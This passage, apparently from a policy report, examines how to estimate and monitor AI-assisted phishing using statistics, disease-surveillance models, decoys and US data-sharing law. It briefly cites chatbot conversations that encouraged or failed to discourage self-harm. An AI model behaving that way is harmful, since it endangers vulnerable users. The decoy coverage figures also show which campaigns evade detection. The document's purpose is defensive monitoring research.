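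### Campaigns outside both lists

Some campaigns have no chance of appearing on either list. An operator might run a small model at home, contact targets only through an encrypted app, and defraud people who never complain. If there are 500 such campaigns besides the 2,000, the lists, their overlap and the estimate all stay the same. More data from the same sources would not help. A third source would help only if it could catch these campaigns, as a bank's records might.

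The example also assumes that platforms know which campaigns used AI. They usually don't, so their list will include emails that people wrote by hand. Providers never see those campaigns, just as they never see the open-weight ones, so the formula estimates the number of all phishing campaigns. To estimate AI misuse, the analyst has to multiply that number by the share of campaigns that used AI, as estimated with a text detector and corrected for its errors in the usual way. That share may be different among the campaigns that the platforms missed.

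### Three or more lists

With a third list, an analyst can measure some of the dependence between lists instead of assuming there is none. A campaign can be on any combination of a provider's, a platform's and a bank's lists, which makes eight combinations. The analyst can count seven of them, but the number of campaigns on no list is unknown. Researchers usually fit a log-linear model to the seven counts, with a rate for each list and extra terms for pairs of lists that overlap more or less than chance would produce. They then use the model to estimate the eighth.

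Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) showed in *Recapture or Precapture?* how unreliable such estimates can be. They used lists from drug treatment, arrests for possession and probation, which held 192,551 people in all who took opiates or crack cocaine in England in 2009–10. Four models fitted the counts perfectly, because each had as many adjustable terms as there were counts, but their estimates of the total number of users ranged from 288,000 to 927,000.

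One of the four models in effect ignores everybody in treatment and applies the two-list method to the rest. Of these, 4,491 were only on the arrest list, 14,038 only on the probation list and 349 on both. The unseen number is then 4,491 × 14,038 / 349, or about 180,600. Adding everyone on the lists, including those in treatment, makes the total about 373,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would pick a different one, which gives 927,000. That would mean 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64 used these drugs, which experts considered infeasible. When a fourth list, of prisoners, was added, the best-fitting estimate was even higher, at 1.6 million.

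Referrals were a large part of the problem. The police and probation services referred some drug users to treatment, which put them on two lists. Jones and colleagues compare this to setting aside some of the fish from the first net and adding them to the second catch. They simulated two populations of 200,000 with referrals, and the usual method estimated them at 173,800 and 306,500. A model that included the right pattern of referrals estimated the second population at 199,800, but they knew the pattern only because they had designed it. For real data, they recommend recording who referred whom, and when.

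Jones, Welton and colleagues (2015), in *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited*, tried several fixes on a smaller problem, estimating the number of people who inject drugs in Bristol. Their three lists contained 2,450 people, and five models that fitted equally well gave totals from 2,740 to 6,890. They removed people whom the criminal justice team had referred to treatment. They also removed patients who had been in treatment since before the year began, reasoning that settled patients were less likely to turn up at a needle exchange or in police custody. The models then agreed much better. Accounting for whether each person had stable housing improved the fit far more than age and sex did. Finally, they added the number of drug deaths in the city and the death rate among people who inject drugs, and estimated a total of 2,770, with an interval from 2,570 to 3,110.

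The same fixes could work for phishing. Analysts could drop campaigns that one company found only through another's lead and treat new campaigns separately from long-running ones. They could also record whatever most affects detection, which might be whether a campaign uses its own domain or a hijacked mailbox. Without such information, it may be better not to publish a total. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) uses five sources on deepfake harm but doesn't claim they add up to an unbiased total. It concludes only that the harm is concentrated in sexual images made without consent, voice-cloning scams and manipulation spread among peers, rather than in fake videos of politicians.

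### Multiplying up from what is reported

The Bristol team's use of deaths resembles the multiplier method, which works backwards from a fairly complete count. If one in 100 people who inject drugs died of an overdose each year, 28 deaths would imply 2,800 such people. Oest and colleagues found that at least 7.42% of visitors to phishing pages later suffered a fraudulent transaction, and a bank could use that rate in a similar way. If it traced 742 such transactions to phishing pages, that would imply that at most 10,000 of its customers had visited them.

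Public health agencies use a longer chain of multipliers for food poisoning. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, start from infections that laboratories have confirmed. A person enters that count only after feeling ill enough to see a doctor, giving a sample, and having a laboratory test for the right germ and find it. The researchers estimated the chance of each step, partly from a survey that asked people with recent diarrhoea whether they had seen a doctor and given a sample. For *Salmonella* Typhimurium, they concluded that there were 39 infections for every confirmed one. They then removed infections that people caught abroad (7%) and those that did not come from food (41%):

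6,287 × 39 × 0.93 × 0.59 ≈ 134,500.

The published estimate is 135,000, with an interval from 63,000 to 227,000. The interval is wide because every step in the calculation is uncertain, and about a tenth of the inputs were judgements rather than measurements.

To apply the same chain to AI-assisted fraud, suppose 40% of victims realise within the year that they were defrauded, 30% of those complain to the police, and 10% of those who complain mention AI. Only 1.2% of victims would then appear in the police count of AI fraud, so the multiplier would be about 83. If 5% of complainants mention AI, the multiplier doubles to 167. A survey can measure whether people complain. To measure how often complainants mention AI, investigators could take campaigns that a provider has confirmed, find the complaints about them and count how many mention AI.

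The Consumer Federation of America bases its multiplier of 7.1 on a single reporting rate. In a 2017 government survey, conducted before chatbots could write a convincing scam, about 14% of fraud victims had reported to law enforcement. The group calls 7.1 conservative because some studies put the rate at 4–5%, which implies multipliers of 20 to 25 and AI-related losses of roughly $18 billion to $22 billion instead of $6.3 billion. The data don't justify choosing one multiplier over another. The FTC, which adjusts for underreporting in its own way, says that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review.

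A change in the multiplier can also look like a change in the true number of cases. Scallan Walter and colleagues estimate 1.87 million foodborne *Campylobacter* infections a year, compared with 845,000 in the estimate published in 2011. Part of the rise came from new laboratory tests that find more infections, and part came from the multiplier, which went from 30.3 to 52.8 when the researchers accounted for more of the reasons people see a doctor. A fraud agency that improves its multiplier should recalculate its old estimates before announcing a trend.

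### Reports that have not arrived yet

Late reports make abuse look less common in recent months than it was. Suppose scammers defraud 200 people every month who will eventually report it. A fifth report it in the same month, half by the end of the next month, 80% by the end of the month after that, and all of them a month later. At the end of June the police have 200 reports about March, 160 about April, 100 about May and 40 about June. A chart of these figures would show fraud falling by 80% in three months, even though the number of victims stayed the same.

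To correct for late reports, the police can divide each month's count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now, a method epidemiologists call nowcasting. That gives 200 for every month. The June estimate is the least reliable because the police multiply the count by five, so ten more or fewer reports change the estimate by 50. The correction also assumes that people keep reporting at the same speed. If a new online form doubles the share who report in the first month, the police will have 80 reports about June, and the old correction will give an estimate of 400. The correction also doesn't count victims who never report.

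Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, applied this correction to the AI Incident Database. The 75 self-driving car incidents in their data took a mean of 170 days to be reported. A few very late reports account for much of that delay, since the curve they fitted implies a median of about 17 days. Deepfake incidents since 2021 were reported much faster, with a median delay of one day and 97.7% reported within four months, so they corrected only the last four months of deepfake data, multiplying the latest month's count by up to five.

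### Choosing a denominator

Even a perfect count of AI misuse can't show whether misuse is becoming more common without a denominator, and different denominators can give opposite answers. Suppose a platform finds 300 campaigns in one year and 360 in the next, while its users grow by 10% and its conversations by 50%. Campaigns per user would rise, but campaigns per conversation would fall.

| Denominator | Year one | Year two | Change in the rate |
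|---|---|---|---|
| A model provider's active accounts | 10 million | 20 million | down 40% |
| Emails delivered | 50 billion | 52 billion | up 15% |
| Adults in the country | 50 million | 50 million | up 20% |

The rate per account may interest a regulator who wants to know whether a product is becoming more dangerous per user. The rate per adult is better for planning police work or victim support, because it describes the risk people face. A provider that published only the rate per account could truthfully report a fall while the public received more phishing. In this example the rate per account is also mismatched, because the platform's 360 campaigns include some that used other companies' models or no model.

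We can't calculate a misuse rate for open-weight models because nobody records how often people use them. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one person may download a model five times and never run it, while another downloads it once and uses it to write a million emails.

Even with a good measure of AI use, an incident rate is unreliable if the incident count is poor. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, records a malware campaign once, however many victims it had, and says that none of its counts estimates how often incidents happen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, compares growth in AI use with an index of incidents and finds that incidents have fallen relative to use. The index includes account bans by Anthropic, which rise when the company spends more on detection, so the proposal argues that the real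 fall is larger. But it also suggests that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents, which would make the real fall smaller. The ratio alone can't show which effect is larger.

### Six phases instead of one number

Abraham and colleagues suggest that officials may not need an exact rate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments matched their measures to phases such as acceleration and decline, even when case counts were incomplete. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for each type of AI incident.

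| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic, at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate is steady and high, and countermeasures have had little effect |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less harm |
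| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and minor because controls work |

Early phases of abuse would call for little more than monitoring, while rapid expansion would justify immediate investigation. Identifying the phase requires less precision than estimating the total amount of abuse. If estimates of AI-assisted phishing ranged from 1,000 to 3,800 campaigns a year, but no method showed a sharp rise, an official could still reasonably call the problem endemic.

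The researchers correct the counts for reporting delay, divide by a measure of use, and adjust for media attention where they think it distorts reporting. A set of rules then assigns each month a phase based on the level and recent trend of the adjusted figures. The researchers had a rare chance to check the result for self-driving cars, because California requires every company testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. They could therefore classify the months from January 2019 to February 2025 twice, once from the AI Incident Database and once from the official collision reports.

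The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 54% of months. The rules put those months in the first phase, which could never match the official record because companies reported collisions every month. But even in the other months, the two classifications agreed only about a third of the time. Reporting delay doesn't explain the disagreement, since shifting one series by up to six months never produced a significant correlation.

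The database's risk score sometimes moved in the wrong direction. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company Cruise suspended its operations, and its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Its risk score rose, however, because journalists were writing about it. A score based on news stories about AI fraud could similarly rise after a large police operation, even if fraud had fallen.

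The trend also depended on whether incidents were adjusted for mileage. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database's incident counts were flat while the rate per million miles declined, though the decline could have been chance. The rate is itself flawed because it divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

Deepfakes have no measure of use equivalent to mileage for cars, so Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's value every 24 months because tools go out of date. They then studied 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. After adjusting for the star total and for Google searches about deepfakes, they found that the risk moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there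 for 43 months.

That shift held under many changes in their assumptions, but the phase they gave it did not. The six-phase rules label the 43 months "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure was reducing the risk. In a finer division of the same data, February to September 2025 had the most incidents, 13.2 a month, but almost average risk, because the star count had grown so much. The researchers say they can't tell whether deepfakes became safer or the star count outgrew the incidents. Stars are a doubtful measure of use in any case, because giving one is free and a fraudster who pays for a commercial voice-cloning service doesn't add any.

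These results are Abraham and colleagues' main argument against automatic triggers, in which a count that passes some threshold sets off a legal duty or an investigation. A count can pass the threshold just because there are more cars on the road. The outcome can also depend too much on where the threshold is set. In the self-driving data, a small change to one cut-off moved 26 months, a fifth of the record, from one phase to another. They therefore want panels of experts to declare the phase, using the statistics as one input. People take such declarations seriously. After a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model", a Guardian headline four days later attributed the finding to a "study".

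Their evidence that experts do better is thin. They read the self-driving reports, set aside the Tesla incidents because human drivers were supervising, and identified three turning points: the arrival of Waymo's cars, the expansion of Cruise, and its withdrawal. Two of these matched important shifts in the official collision data. But the same people had already analysed that data, and they knew what had happened to Cruise. A better test would ask experts who had never seen the official record to date the changes from the news reports, then compare their dates with the record. The paper also doesn't weigh the advantage that companies can't lobby automatic triggers. A threshold that required the panel to meet and publish its reasons, without deciding the outcome, would keep some of that advantage.

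## What disease surveillance offers as a design

Public health agencies also work from incomplete counts. Most people with flu never see a doctor, and doctors do not test every patient. To compensate, agencies combine several partial sources and decide in advance what counts as a case, who must report it and what number should raise an alarm. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee et al., 2001) sets out how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) judges such systems. Under these guidelines, a system is useful only if it helps prevent or control a disease, or improves understanding of it.

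AI researchers have begun to borrow from this work. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* offers a standard form of question: how many harmful events occur in a given period among certain subjects with a certain exposure? An analyst then estimates the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure, and uses them to label the problem escalating, mitigating, concentrating or receding, or unclassifiable if the evidence is too weak. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes national teams that would track patterns such as AI-generated attack code and give early warning. The phishing counterparts below are illustrations, not rules that any agency uses.

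### A case definition for AI-assisted phishing

Medical case definitions combine symptoms, laboratory results and circumstances such as contact with a known patient. They usually grade cases as suspected, probable or confirmed. A shared definition makes reports from different places comparable.

It also has to specify the unit being counted. The classification framework was tested on conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were composite reports, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Nearly all of the increase in conversations must come from the composite reports.

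A definition of AI-assisted phishing needs separate evidence that someone is running a phishing campaign and that an AI model helped. In the table, each campaign's overall grade is the lower of its grades for these two claims.

| Grade | Evidence of a phishing campaign | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Two or more recipients report messages that share a link, sender or wording | A weak sign, such as a text detector's flag |
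| Probable | An analyst finds that the link leads to a false login page, or that the payment request is false | The message contains a leftover reply from a model, or its sending address also opened an account with a model provider |
| Confirmed | Same as probable | A provider's records or a seized computer show a model producing the text before the first message went out |
| Ruled out | The message is genuine, or part of an authorised exercise | The only matching record comes from a recipient who asked whether the message was a scam |

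If a phishing campaign shows no sign of AI, analysts should record its AI use as unknown, because either a person or a model could have written the messages. The emails that Czybik and colleagues sent to university staff would be excluded because they were part of an exercise, although models wrote most of them. The dating-app studio's personas did not impersonate anyone the targets already trusted, so it would not count either, and romance fraud would need its own definition.

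Campaigns written with a model on the operator's own computer would rarely be graded above "probable", because only seizing the computer could confirm them. If operators moved to open-weight models, confirmed cases would fall while probable ones rose, so a monitoring body should publish the count for each grade separately.

### Which cases companies would have to report

Doctors must report certain diseases by law, and countries have similar duties to one another. CDC's *International Health Regulations* explains the rules that bind members of the World Health Organization (WHO). Countries must always notify WHO of four diseases: smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, and human flu of a new subtype. For any other event, a country answers four questions and notifies WHO if at least two answers are yes. Countries can therefore report a disease that is not yet on any list.

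The same approach could work for monitoring AI misuse. The table adapts the questions and applies them to the invented Larkfield campaign and to the 2026 attacks through hotel Wi-Fi.

| Question for a disease | Question for misuse | Larkfield notice | Hotel Wi-Fi attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Is the harm serious? | No, unless many customers lose money | Yes, theft from officials and drone makers |
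| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Is the method new? | No | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Is it likely to reach other platforms or countries? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Might companies block a service that honest people use? | No | Possibly |

The Larkfield campaign gets one yes, so companies would count it without sending a special notice. The hotel attacks get at least three.

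Countries have up to 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to notify WHO. A three-day process would be much too slow for a phishing domain, since the average phishing attack lasts 21 hours. Notification is better suited to new methods, while companies exchange domains directly.

Waiting for certainty also delays reporting. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* says that officials notify WHO of a listed disease within 24 hours of confirmation, but may discuss a strongly suspected case earlier. Under amendments adopted in 2024, reprinted in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), countries "should", rather than "may", keep WHO advised of events they cannot yet assess. A model provider could likewise report a probable case before it finished linking the accounts.

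Under the amendments, if WHO learns of a possible emergency from a source other than the affected country, and that country declines its help, WHO should tell other countries when the risk is large enough. If a bank gave a monitoring body a lead about one provider's customers, the body would need a similar rule for when the provider didn't reply.

Most AI developers currently have no comparable duty. According to the classification framework, existing rules in the EU and California mainly cover high-risk systems, the largest models or catastrophic harm. These rules would rarely apply to ordinary phishing.

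### Sentinel sites and early symptoms

A sentinel site is a source chosen to supply detailed, regular data in place of complete coverage. For example, nearly 3,000 US healthcare providers send CDC a weekly count of patients with flu-like illness and of all patients they saw. The total serves as the denominator for calculating the share of patients with flu-like illness.

Hospitals can go further by testing everyone who meets a broad description. *The Global Influenza Hospital Surveillance Network* describes a project that has enrolled more than 168,000 patients with acute respiratory illness since 2012, using one protocol at more than 100 hospitals. About 16% had influenza and 27% had other respiratory viruses. The hospitals could not have calculated those shares if they had enrolled only patients whose doctors suspected flu.

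For phishing, 200 organisations of different sizes and sectors could forward every suspicious message their staff report, along with how many staff they have. Analysts would examine all the messages, not only those that somebody thought AI had written. Organisations that volunteer would probably have better security than most, so the monitoring body would also have to recruit some small firms and schools that would not volunteer.

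A system for monitoring AI misuse could also ask for reports instead of waiting for them. In 1983, Kentucky health officials sought out reports of hepatitis A, at a direct cost of $4,299. German and colleagues report that the effort found nine cases that the usual system would have missed. Treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven more cases, at about $600 per case prevented.

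Some systems count symptoms because laboratory results take too long. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* gives CDC's definition of flu-like illness as a fever of at least 37.8°C with a cough or sore throat and no other known cause. Across studies, 20% to 70% of such patients tested positive for influenza during flu season. If flu-like illness rose by half while the share with influenza fell from 70% to 20%, influenza cases would fall by more than half.

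The early symptoms of phishing include new domains that resemble a bank's name, calls to the bank's helpline, and people asking a chatbot whether a message is genuine. These can appear before anyone loses money, but they can also have innocent causes, such as a real letter from the bank that looks like a scam.

### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, shows the risk of relying on such signals. It estimated flu-like illness from the frequency of 45 search queries and published its figures a week or two before CDC did. In the 2007–08 season, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's across nine regions.

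Google Flu Trends then missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic in the United States, and in 2012–13 it put the flu peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. That winter it estimated more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC did. Its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011.

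Part of the problem was how Google chose the queries. It searched 50 million terms for those that best fitted 1,152 data points, and some terms, such as searches about high school basketball, followed winter more than flu and had to be weeded out. Changes to the search engine probably made the problem worse. Google had begun to suggest searches for flu treatments to people who looked up flu, and to show possible diagnoses to people who looked up symptoms such as a fever or cough, so flu searches could rise without any more illness.

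Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, partly defend the system. CDC's first figures also contain errors, because some clinics report late. Outside the 2012–13 season, the mean squared error of Google's estimates was about 2.5 times that of CDC's first figures. In 2012–13 it was 33 times as large. Kandula and Shaman then corrected Google's estimates each week using the previous three weeks of clinic data. This cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and made the estimates more accurate than CDC's first figures. Adding the corrected estimates also improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in every season and in all but two regions.

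A provider that counts scam questions could use the same correction. Suppose that in a typical week users ask its chatbot about 4,000 suspicious messages and analysts confirm 100 campaigns. The provider then adds a button labelled "Is this a scam?" and questions double. At the old ratio of 40 questions per campaign, it would estimate 200 campaigns. When analysts confirm 100 again, they change the ratio to 80, and the next estimate is right. The error lasts until analysts confirm the campaigns, instead of two years.

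### Decoys that nobody has to report

People with COVID-19 shed the virus into sewers whether or not they feel ill or see a doctor. *Avian influenza and One Health* explains that wastewater monitoring was especially useful during the pandemic because so many infections caused no symptoms. This monitoring works only where somebody collects samples, and *Elements of Viral Outbreak Preparedness* warns that coverage remains fragmented and delayed, particularly in poorer places.

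Decoy mailboxes and phone numbers have a similar advantage, because they count messages whether or not a victim notices or complains. Suppose a country has 50 million email addresses, and 10,000 of them, or one in 5,000, are decoys that campaign operators cannot tell from the rest. A campaign sent to a million random addresses would reach about 200 decoys. One sent to 5,000 addresses would have about a 63% chance of reaching at least one decoy, and one sent to 100 addresses would have about a 2% chance.

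Decoys therefore measure bulk phishing well and targeted phishing very badly. Operators who write personalised emails choose people with public profiles, so some decoys would need an invented job and a web page. Operators who use stolen customer lists would not email any of these decoys. To detect these operators, a company could add invented customers to its own database. A scam sent to an invented customer would also show that somebody had stolen the list.

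Like sewage, a decoy gives no information about what happened to the people exposed. It cannot show how many recipients typed in a password.

### One signal, from arrival to alert

Analysts look at a signal only when it reaches a threshold. Suppose the decoys receive an average of one message a day that mentions Larkfield Bank, and the system watches 50 brands with the same average. If messages arrive independently, a threshold of four a day would produce about 350 false alarms a year, almost one a day. A threshold of six would produce about 11. The higher threshold would take less analyst time, but it would miss a campaign that reached only four or five decoys.

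At 8:00 on a Tuesday, the Larkfield operator begins sending the notice to 60,000 addresses over two hours. Around 9:00, the sixth copy to reach a decoy triggers an alarm. An analyst opens the link on an isolated machine and finds a false login page. This establishes that the notice is phishing, but the only evidence of AI use is a text detector's flag, so the case is graded "suspected".

By 9:30 the analyst has sent the domain to browsers, email platforms and the bank without waiting for a better grade. The email platforms stop the remaining messages and remove unread copies from inboxes. The bank matches some visitors to the fake page with recent customer logins and resets those customers' passwords.

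Model providers also receive the domain and the wording. At 11:30 one of them finds that five accounts drafted the notice the previous Thursday, and the case becomes "confirmed". It bans the accounts and passes on two more domains from the same conversations, and the platforms block those domains before the operator can use them.

By noon, 12 decoys have received the notice, which implies about 60,000 recipients (range roughly 30,000 to 105,000). The following week, a customer's complaint reports a loss of £3,000, an amount no other source supplied.

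The people who reported the message should then hear what happened. German and colleagues list what makes people willing to take part in a surveillance system, including credit for their contribution, results sent back to them and little demand on their time. A school that forwards ten messages could learn the same day which were phishing, and receive a list of domains used to target other schools.

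Oest and colleagues measured a delay of nine hours after the first visit, so a warning 90 minutes after the first message would be much faster. But the example assumes a bulk campaign, an analyst on duty and an operator who used a cooperating provider.

### Scoring the sources that already exist

German and colleagues assess a surveillance system on nine attributes. The table rates the three main sources of evidence on AI-assisted phishing on each attribute. The scores are judgements, and another analyst might rate some of them a grade higher or lower.

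| Attribute | Provider logs | Platform data | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity: ease of operation | Poor: investigators must read and link accounts | Fair: mostly automatic, but AI use needs a separate test | Good: one form |
| Flexibility: ease of adapting to new needs | Good: staff can search stored logs for a new pattern | Good: platforms update filters often | Poor: a new form breaks the series |
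| Data quality: complete and valid records | Fair: full prompts, often false account details | Good on delivery, poor on AI use | Fair: good on losses, weak on methods |
| Acceptability: willingness to take part | Fair: companies choose what to publish | Fair: some share leads, few share totals | Poor: most victims never complain |
| Sensitivity: share of cases found | Poor: none of the campaigns on other models | Good for bulk email, poor for targeted or encrypted messages | Poor |
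| Predictive value: share of reported cases that are real | Poor for automatic flags, good after investigation | Good for phishing, poor for AI use | Fair for fraud, poor for AI use |
| Representativeness: resemblance to all cases | Poor: only users of one company | Fair: many kinds of recipient, one company | Poor: large losses probably overrepresented |
| Timeliness: speed | Good: sometimes before the first message | Good: minutes or hours | Poor: days to years |
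| Stability: reliable and available when needed | Fair: retention rules and classifiers change | Fair: filters change | Fair: permanent agencies, occasional new systems |

The attributes that matter depend on the purpose, so adding up the scores would be a mistake. A body that wants to block domains needs timeliness and a high predictive value and can ignore complaints, but complaints, despite their low scores, are needed to find out who loses money.

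No source is very representative, so decoys and sentinel sites would help more than another feed of the same kind. German and colleagues note that a system with low sensitivity can still show a trend if its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. Provider logs often don't meet this condition, because operators move between models.

Improving one attribute of a surveillance system can leave another unchanged. German and colleagues cite a comparison in which active surveillance found more cases than waiting for doctors to report them, but did not find them sooner.

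### Why laboratories keep sending samples

The global influenza network shows why organisations stay in a voluntary system. It dates from 1952 and, according to *In Memoriam*, now includes more than 160 national centres in 136 countries. According to WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026), its seven main laboratories use the network's samples and data to help WHO recommend, twice a year, which strains the next vaccines should contain, and to supply other laboratories with reagents and reference panels. The main laboratories gain standing at home, which helps them win funding.

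The counterpart to the reference panels would be a shared set of emails of known origin, renewed with each generation of models, that every company could use to measure its text detector in the same way. A small email provider would have a reason to contribute its data if it received a tested detector in return.

Sharing broke down when contributors thought others were taking the benefits. During the 2006 outbreak of H5N1 bird flu, researchers had restricted access to data on people who had died. *Avian influenza and One Health* describes the response, a database called GISAID that opened in 2008. Contributors keep ownership of their data and receive credit, and users must accept conditions of access. A separate agreement in 2011 linked the sharing of viruses to fairer access to vaccines. A model provider might also share more if it kept control over how others used its records.

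WHO also extended the network to respiratory syncytial virus in 2015 and the COVID-19 virus in 2020, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*. Phishing could similarly give companies a common problem on which to build monitoring habits that they can later use for rarer kinds of misuse.

Politics can still damage such arrangements. HHS (2025), the US health department, announced in July 2025 that the United States had rejected the amended health regulations, arguing that they would let WHO order lockdowns. The objection is weak, since the amended text provides for recommendations, but it shows how easily a reporting duty can look like a transfer of power. Even so, WHO still counted a US laboratory among the network's main centres in April 2026.

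### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a flu virus, a phishing operator may read the weekly surveillance bulletin and can respond by changing tactics or moving to another model, so a surveillance system can alter the misuse it measures.

Public health has faced a milder version of this problem with antibiotics. Bacteria evolve resistance to the drugs doctors prescribe, so agencies keep testing and change the treatment. Since 1986, selected US clinics have collected samples from the first 25 men with gonorrhoea each month, and laboratories have tested them against several drugs. In 2007 CDC stopped recommending fluoroquinolones, a class of antibiotics, for gonorrhoea because resistance had become too common. The programme is designed to track changes in resistance by sampling the same way each month. Running every new text detector on mail from the same sentinel sites would do something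 similar.

Unlike bacteria in a monitored clinic, operators can deliberately leave a monitored provider, so payment fraud is a closer comparison. After British banks introduced chip and PIN cards in the mid-2000s, criminals turned increasingly to telephone and internet purchases, which didn't require the chip. The banks could see the shift because they counted losses by both routes. Similarly, recipient-side data would still record phishing after operators had switched models. Operators can try to avoid decoys too, but they still have to message people they don't know, and the monitoring body can replace decoys regularly.

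The second weakness is harder to fix. When a clinic can't tell whether a patient has flu, a laboratory test usually can, but no test can establish whether a model wrote an email. Text detectors can estimate the share of machine-written mail, but nobody can check that estimate by testing a sample of the messages.

Defenders often don't need to know whether AI wrote a phishing notice. Browsers block the Larkfield domain and the bank resets passwords either way. The system could report the total number of phishing campaigns as its main figure and publish the AI share separately, with its uncertainty. It could also follow the classification framework's rule that analysts should decline to give an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. But a regulator who wants to know how much harm AI adds would still need the AI share, which is the hardest figure to obtain.

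Competition can also discourage providers from reporting misuse. A hospital loses little by reporting a case of measles, but a model provider that reports 500 phishing accounts may look worse than a rival that reports none, even if the rival never looked for any. Polio surveillance has a good way to tell when a low count probably reflects poor detection. Many conditions besides polio can suddenly paralyse a child, so health officials expect every district to find at least one such non-polio case a year per 100,000 children under 15. A district that finds none probably has poor surveillance. Providers could have a similar minimum for suspected accounts that they investigated and ruled out, adjusted for their number of users. A company could still meet the minimum with trivial cases, so auditors would have to read a sample.

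Publishing surveillance findings can help offenders avoid detection. Disease agencies have little experience of this problem, although they do withhold details when a small number of cases could identify a patient. A domain that has already reached thousands of inboxes is hardly secret, and publishing it protects people, but thresholds, decoy addresses and detection rules should stay private.

Secrecy makes a monitoring system harder to check. Google never published the 45 search terms behind Google Flu Trends, so outsiders couldn't reproduce its estimates or find the cause of its errors. Independent researchers with confidential access to a misuse monitor's rules could check it without revealing those rules to operators.

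## Who may share what, and who would run the system

In the Larkfield example, organisations shared a scam domain, the wording of a notice, the records of five accounts and details of a customer's loss within about a week. The law treats each differently. It also matters who receives them, because a company may be allowed to tell a rival something that it is not allowed to volunteer to the police.

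### What US law allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer communication or computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with exceptions listed in the text reprinted by FindLaw. A company may disclose contents if the sender or a recipient consents, or if it needs to protect its own rights or property. It may give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, though contents flagged by a classifier built to look for fraud may not count as inadvertently obtained. It may also disclose contents to a government body in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The apparent detention of workers in the Cambodian scam network might qualify as such an emergency, but a stolen password would not.

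A company may give customer records, such as names and network addresses, to anyone except a government body, which can normally get them only through legal process or in an emergency. A model provider can therefore tell WhatsApp which phone number opened a suspicious account, but normally can't volunteer it to the FBI.

Consent makes reported messages the easiest content to share. A Larkfield customer who reports the fake notice is its recipient, so she can agree to let the platform share it. A model provider can't get consent this way, because the person who typed the prompt is the scammer. Providers usually rely on their privacy policies as a form of consent, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that the legal basis for this is often in doubt.

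The Act is older than the web and does not mention chatbots, but Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act protects both prompts and answers, since courts have long treated what people type into websites as electronic communications. US investigators cited the Act in a warrant to OpenAI, although she concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. OpenAI's policy is to give US police a user's content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent.

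In 2024, a California appeals court read the Act much more narrowly in a case where a murder defendant sought his dead brother's messages from Snap and Meta. The court held that the Act does not protect content that a company may also use for its own profit-making purposes, which could include scanning for malware (Pell and Salgado, 2024, *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*). By that reasoning, a model provider that runs classifiers could give its users' prompts to anyone. Companies could freely exchange evidence of fraud but could also sell private conversations. The digital-rights group EFF urged the state's supreme court to overrule the decision.

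For technical threats, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes many of these obstacles. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies may share threat information with one another and with the federal government, and that the Act shields them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they do. They must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. The U.S. Code (2020) definition of a threat indicator includes ways of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker past a security control. This fits a fake login page but not a romance scam, in which the victim willingly sends money and nobody defeats a security control.

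The 2015 Act matters most when an indicator comes from a prompt. A domain that the Larkfield operator typed into a prompt is part of the prompt's contents, so a provider needs a legal basis to pass it to an email platform. The Act is a clearer basis than the exception for protecting the provider's own property.

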